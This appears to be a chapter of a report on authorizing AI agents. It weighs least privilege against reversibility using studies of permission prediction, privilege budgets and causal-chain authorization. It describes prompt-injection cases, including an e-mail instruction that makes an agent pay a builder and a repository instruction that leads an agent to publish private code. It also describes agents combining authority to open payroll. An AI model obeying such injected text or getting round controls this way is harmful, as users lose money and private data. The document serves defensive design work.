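The two deployers planning a training morning each had to settle five questions before they could label any calls. A deployer who wants to avoid that work might return to least privilege and give the agent only the permissions its task needs. That would help only if it is easier to establish what a task needs than what someone can undo.

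### What a task needs

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the principle of least privilege its standard wording, that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This assumes that every job has one least set. To test this assumption, we can define a set of permissions as sufficient for a task if some plan completes the task using only those permissions, and as minimal if it is sufficient but removing any one permission would make it insufficient.

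Suppose a manager asks an agent to get a report to a new colleague. The agent could copy the file into the colleague's folder, which requires permission to read the file and to write to the folder. Or it could change the access settings on the original, which requires permission to administer the file. Both sets of permissions are minimal, and neither contains the other. If the deployer counts permissions, changing the settings needs less privilege, because it takes one permission instead of two. But Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Copying then needs less privilege, because it scores 4 and changing the settings scores 9. The principle of least privilege doesn't give a single answer here until somebody has chosen the weights.

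"Complete the job" leaves room for judgement too. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe a user asking an agent to summarise issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss faults. The agent finds that the issue depends on another and decides to summarise both. Whether it needed access to the second issue depends on how thorough the summary had to be.

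Even when the standard is clear, the facts needed to apply it may not be available in time. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An Android app usually does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance and an analyst can check the list against the code. The permissions an agent needs depend on a request in ordinary language, which can change. If the user asks it to comment on issue 745, it needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, it no longer needs permission to comment. The software could clear the agent's context and work out the permissions again, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the software keeps the context, text from an untrusted web page may influence which permissions the agent gets next.

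*Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent's authority has to be judged against the purpose of each action, because the agent plans its actions as it works.

### Predicting permissions from the task description

Noyan (2026), however, concludes that least privilege for each task is feasible. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested whether software can predict the permissions a task needs from the user's request. Companies settled for giving permissions to roles, such as "accountant", because no administrator had time to reset every employee's access for every task. But an agent's task arrives as text, which a small program can read in a fraction of a second.

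Noyan's test used an invented company with six departments and a written policy. The dataset contained 600 task descriptions, each labelled with the minimum permissions the task required from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending external e-mail. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. Noyan gave each permission a risk weight of 1, 2 or 3, so an agent with all 15 had a total of 31, and compared methods by how much of that total they removed.

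| Method | Weighted permissions removed | Test tasks left without a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits for each department | 27.9% | 2% |
| Predicting permissions from the task | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both together | 84.4% | 23% |

An independent expert also relabelled tasks for necessary privilege, and agreement with the original labels reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement. The only published comparison for reversibility is one co-author's AI-assisted review of a registry, which matched the registry about half the time. On the evidence so far, assessors agree more about necessary privilege than about reversibility.

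It is less certain how far that result extends. The expert judged whether each of 15 broad permissions applied to a described task at a company whose policy explains what each department does. Each description had only one labelled set of permissions, so the test didn't cover tasks with several minimal sets or goals as loose as minimising a server's downtime.

The 84 per cent figure includes permissions that the software removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that software fit for real use should leave fewer than 10 per cent of tasks without a needed permission and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the 15) of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model that Noyan gave a few examples instead of training, left only 11 per cent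 of tasks without a needed permission, but it gave 42 per cent of tasks more permissions than they needed, compared with 23 per cent for RoBERTa-large on comparable settings. All the descriptions were of legitimate work, so nobody has tested how the software handles a request that an attacker has tampered with.

Noyan traces much of the remaining error to the list of permissions. "Read the database" covers both a price list and the payroll, and that one permission accounted for a quarter of the cases in which the software granted too much. Noyan suggests splitting it by the sensitivity of the data. A longer list would fit each task more closely, but it would give assessors more to disagree about. The permissions a task needs therefore depend on which permissions are on the list, much as the reversibility of removing Ana from a folder depended on the list of facts.

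### Charging for extra permissions

Parkinson and colleagues don't try to settle what a task needs before it begins. Their example is a coding assistant with a common type of GitHub access token, which lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, on every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. The next task may be to fix some code, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository.

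Under what they call elastic least privilege, the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can obtain more, up to a limit set by its owner, but it pays for them by the minute from a budget that refills over time. Extra permissions expire, and the agent can return them early to save money. The software also refuses outright any session that would combine untrusted text, private data and a channel that can send information out or change things. Without surcharges, the price is

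cost per minute = *s* × (sum of the weights of the extra permissions), with *s* = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already contains. With one of the three elements present, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The software never grants the third.

Suppose an agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted text, and must repair code in a public repository. Read access to the code has a weight of 1 and uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a weight of 3 and opens an outside channel, so the rate for both becomes 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. A small increase for repeated requests raises it to 14. If the agent reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for six more, it uses 9 + 84 = 93 units. If it had requested both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240.

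Parkinson and colleagues chose these values to illustrate the idea, and warn against treating the simulation as an empirical result. Whether real agents would pick the plan that uses less of the budget is an open question. The definition also still depends on judgement, because the owner or the security team has to choose about a dozen settings, including the weights, the size of the budget and how fast it refills. The ceiling on dangerous combinations and the bound on how much extra authority an agent can hold work with any positive weights, so a poor choice of weights mostly makes the agent inconvenient to use or the bound too loose to be useful.

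The budget limits how much authority an agent can hold and for how long, but not the damage it can do in that time. Because a disclosure takes only seconds, Parkinson and colleagues recommend that authority "whose misuse cannot be undone" should be forbidden or need approval at each use. Their version of least privilege therefore relies on reversibility for the most dangerous cases.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) raises a problem for any method that examines one agent at a time. An agent that can't open the payroll may be able to approve another agent's request to open it. Each agent has only the privileges its own task needs, but together they can open the payroll when nobody intended them to. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence one another and examining the links stronger than a threshold chosen by the owner of the security policy. Reversibility has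 the same problem when two agents each delete one of the last two copies of a contract, because either deletion alone could have been undone.

### Comparing the two criteria

| Test | Necessary privilege | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Do the facts settle the answer? | Yes, once someone has chosen the list of permissions, their weights and how well the job must be done | Yes, once someone has chosen the state to restore, who may restore it, how to treat disclosure, the budget and the undo window |
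| Can anyone know the facts beforehand? | They depend partly on a plan that the agent has not made yet | A gate can check copies, access rights and refund terms, but not how other people will react or when somebody will notice a mistake |
| Do assessors agree? | Very high agreement on 15 permissions in invented tasks | No independent test |

Reversibility and necessary privilege both require someone to make choices before they are well defined. Reversibility's main advantage is that those choices last longer. Suppose an office gives its agent 200 different tasks a day, all of which use the same 40 tools. To apply least privilege to each task, the office has to work out 200 sets of permissions every day. To apply a reversibility rule, it has to rate the 40 tools, with conditions for particular arguments, and revise the ratings when the tools or the backup arrangements change. Software like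 Noyan's makes it easy to predict the 200 sets of permissions, but in the test about one in five predictions left the agent unable to finish its task.

A deployer can also test reversibility directly by deleting a sample file and restoring it. A successful restore is good evidence that the next deletion of the same kind can be undone under similar conditions. The deployer can test necessity by withdrawing a permission and seeing whether the agent still completes the task. But a failure shows only that this agent didn't find another route on this occasion, and even a clear result applies only to that task.

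The settings for reversibility are also easy to write down. An auditor can check a sentence such as "the owner can restore the file alone, within 30 days, for less than 20 euros." Canonaco and colleagues go further and include the budget in the definition as a number, so anyone who disagrees with the result can see which number to argue about. It is harder to state as briefly how thorough a summary must be.

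The case against reversibility is that all five settings are judgements, and a deployer may not realise they have been made. If a deployer installs a ready-made registry, whoever wrote it has already decided whether a calendar notification counts as a disclosure. Reversibility also depends partly on what other people decide. Whether a hotel will waive its cancellation fee is no easier to predict than an agent's plan, and the deployer has less control over it, because it can tell the agent to plan in advance but can't tell the hotel to.

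Reversibility also depends partly on the agent's purpose. Purpose matters when a rule distinguishes intended delivery from incidental notification, or when applying the rule depends on whether a traveller would accept a partial refund. A stricter rule can leave purpose out, which makes the definition clearer, but the deployer must then accept more interruptions.

### Serious harm that is easy to reverse

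Even a clear reversibility rule would sort some actions badly. Suppose an agent at a care home mutes the night telephone while tidying up notification settings. Anyone can turn the sound back on in a second, but until someone does, nobody will answer a resident who calls for help. The same agent might e-mail a supplier "Thanks, received". The agent can't withdraw the message once the supplier has read it, but it would have no reason to.

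One response is to include the resident's safety in the state that must be restored, so that muting the telephone counts as irreversible. But every other action that might lead to harm while it lasts would then count as irreversible too, which would bring the definition closer to the reading on which nothing can be undone. It is simpler to leave safety out of the definition of reversibility and ask separately how much harm a mistake could do.

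A recovery budget doesn't answer that second question, because it leaves out the harm done before the action is undone. For the telephone, that is nearly all the possible harm.

The thank-you e-mail has the opposite problem. Under the earlier assumptions about approval costs and error rates, asking for approval is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than 200 euros, and a badly worded thank-you message might cost about one euro.

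A deployer who adds severity to a rule has another vague word to define. For example, the severity of a missed call depends on who is calling. An action may also affect people the deployer hasn't considered. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) contrasts work on code, where a developer can often roll back changes locally, with customer service, where an agent's actions affect other people's money, travel and orders. Local recovery often doesn't undo the effects on other people.

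Still, a severity rule can avoid ranking every action by listing a few that always need approval, such as any that affect alarms, telephones or medical equipment, and a few that never do, such as sending a standard acknowledgement to an existing supplier. The reversibility rule can cover the rest. The exempt actions need a daily cap, because a faulty agent could thank the same supplier 4,000 times and do real harm even though each message is trivial.

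Severity also can't replace reversibility. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the policy that required confirmation only for high-severity actions interrupted the least but held fewer than a third of the attackers' actions.

### When the user asked for something irreversible

Some irreversible actions are exactly what the user wants. A couple may ask an agent to send their wedding invitations, and a photographer may ask it to delete last year's rejected pictures for good. A gate that checks only reversibility will stop these actions whether the user asked for them or the agent misunderstood its instructions. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to consider whether the task called for the action, which the deployer hoped to avoid by checking reversibility.

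Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, treat the central question of authorization as whether the agent's particular action falls within what the right person delegated, in the present context. They do not consider a valid credential sufficient.

*Same Action, Different Justification*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests how well software can make that distinction. Its benchmark consists of matched pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair lead to the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and arguments, but only one has a proper justification. For example, an agent might pay a builder 400 euros in both cases, once because the householder asked for the payment and once because of an instruction hidden in an e-mail it was reading. A defence separates the pair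 if it allows the first payment and blocks the second.

The benchmark has five families of pairs. The table shows whether each defence could separate them.

| What distinguishes the two sides | Keyword filter | Model as judge, base test | Three other model judges | Causal-chain authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible intent (two families) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ambiguous intent | No | No | Depends on the model | Yes |
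| The scope of what the user delegated | No | No | Almost never | Yes |
| Whether a verified chain leads back to the user | No | No | Almost never | Yes |

The keyword filter could not distinguish the two sides of a pair because it examined only the action, which was identical on both. A reversibility gate would have the same problem, since it would give both sides the same class. The language-model judges did well when the user's words revealed the difference. When the difference was a missing link between the user and the action, they mostly allowed the action on both sides. Stronger models made the same mistake on these pairs, so the problem was probably the information available to the judges.

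Causal-chain authorization, the paper's method, checks the record of how an action came about, including where the instruction originated, what the user delegated, and whether the record is complete. It separated every family and typically took 0.1 milliseconds per decision. The comparison with the judges favours it, because the benchmark supplies this record and guarantees that it is trustworthy, whereas the judges were given only the action and, at most, the user's input. Few offices have such records for everything an agent reads. The method also has limits that better records wouldn't remove. If the householder did ask the agent to pay the builder's invoice, but somebody has altered the amount, the chain is intact but the payment is wrong. The method also can't evaluate conditions, such as an instruction to pay only if the work is finished.

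Whether a user requested an action is a narrower question than whether the task needed it. If the couple approved a guest list and the wording of the invitation, a record of that approval is enough to check whether a particular invitation matches. If they asked the agent to "organise the party", they didn't request a non-refundable deposit on any particular hall. A record could show that the deposit arose from their request, but not whether the party needed that hall. Open-ended tasks therefore raise the same difficulties as defining necessary privilege.

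Having a person approve actions before the agent takes them can reduce these difficulties, because it is easier to judge one proposal than to specify all the acceptable ones in advance. The couple might be unable to list every payment that organising a party requires, but when the agent proposes a 600-euro deposit on a hall for 80 people, they can probably tell whether that is what they had in mind. This works best if the approval request goes to the person who set the task, because a supervisor who knows nothing about the party can judge only whether the payment looks normal.

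Asking users for approval also works only if they read the prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite a software company whose users approved 93 per cent of its coding agent's requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who approves nearly everything can easily miss a harmful one. Parkinson and colleagues also recommend building the explanation in a prompt from facts held by the permission system. If the agent writes the explanation and an attacker's text has misled it, the explanation will mislead the user too.

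### How often the question of need remains

One possible compromise is for a deployer to allow reversible, low-severity actions whether or not the task needs them, and to check need only for the rest. The fewer actions that remain to be checked, the more work this saves.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of calls appeared irreversible, which suggests that very few would need approval if the requirement covered only those calls. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the session guard requested approval for 22 per cent of the 8,761 calls in benign runs, but its requests also covered compensable actions and web requests that might leak data.

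The guard saved no requests compared with the rule that required one for every change, because almost none of the changes in those runs qualified to proceed without one. Similarly, only 31 of the registry's 203 tools that do more than read (15 per cent) have a basic rating of R1.

A reversibility rule should reduce interruptions more where agents edit files that have saved copies. Suppose a coding agent makes 150 calls to read files, 90 to edit files with saved copies, and 10 to publish its work or change shared systems. A rule requiring approval for every change would interrupt 100 times, and a reversibility rule 10 times. If an airline's customer service agent reads six records, changes a booking and issues a refund, both rules interrupt twice. A more careful definition of reversibility would not change that. The airline would have to make the actions reversible, for example by holding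 each refund for an hour and having someone check the pending refunds.

Checking need only for irreversible actions also leaves out reading. Under such a rule, an agent can open anything its account can reach, including the payroll, unless opening it sends data out. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a hidden instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A gate that stopped the publication would have prevented the disclosure, but if the gate had failed, a token that covered only the public repository would still have left the agent with nothing private to publish.

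A deployer could therefore use fixed limits to keep the agent away from data that its department never uses, and predict permissions task by task only for irreversible actions. The missing permissions were spread almost evenly over twelve of the fifteen that Noyan studied, so if four of those twelve allowed irreversible actions, predicting only those four might avoid roughly two-thirds of the failures. When Noyan replaced the prediction for external e-mail with a fixed list, the share of tasks missing a permission they needed fell from 21 to 18 per cent and precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940. Noyan calls this a proof of concept and did not test the wider combination of fixed limits and predictions for irreversible actions. The agent would also hold more reversible permissions than its task needed, so the deployer would depend on being able to undo its actions.
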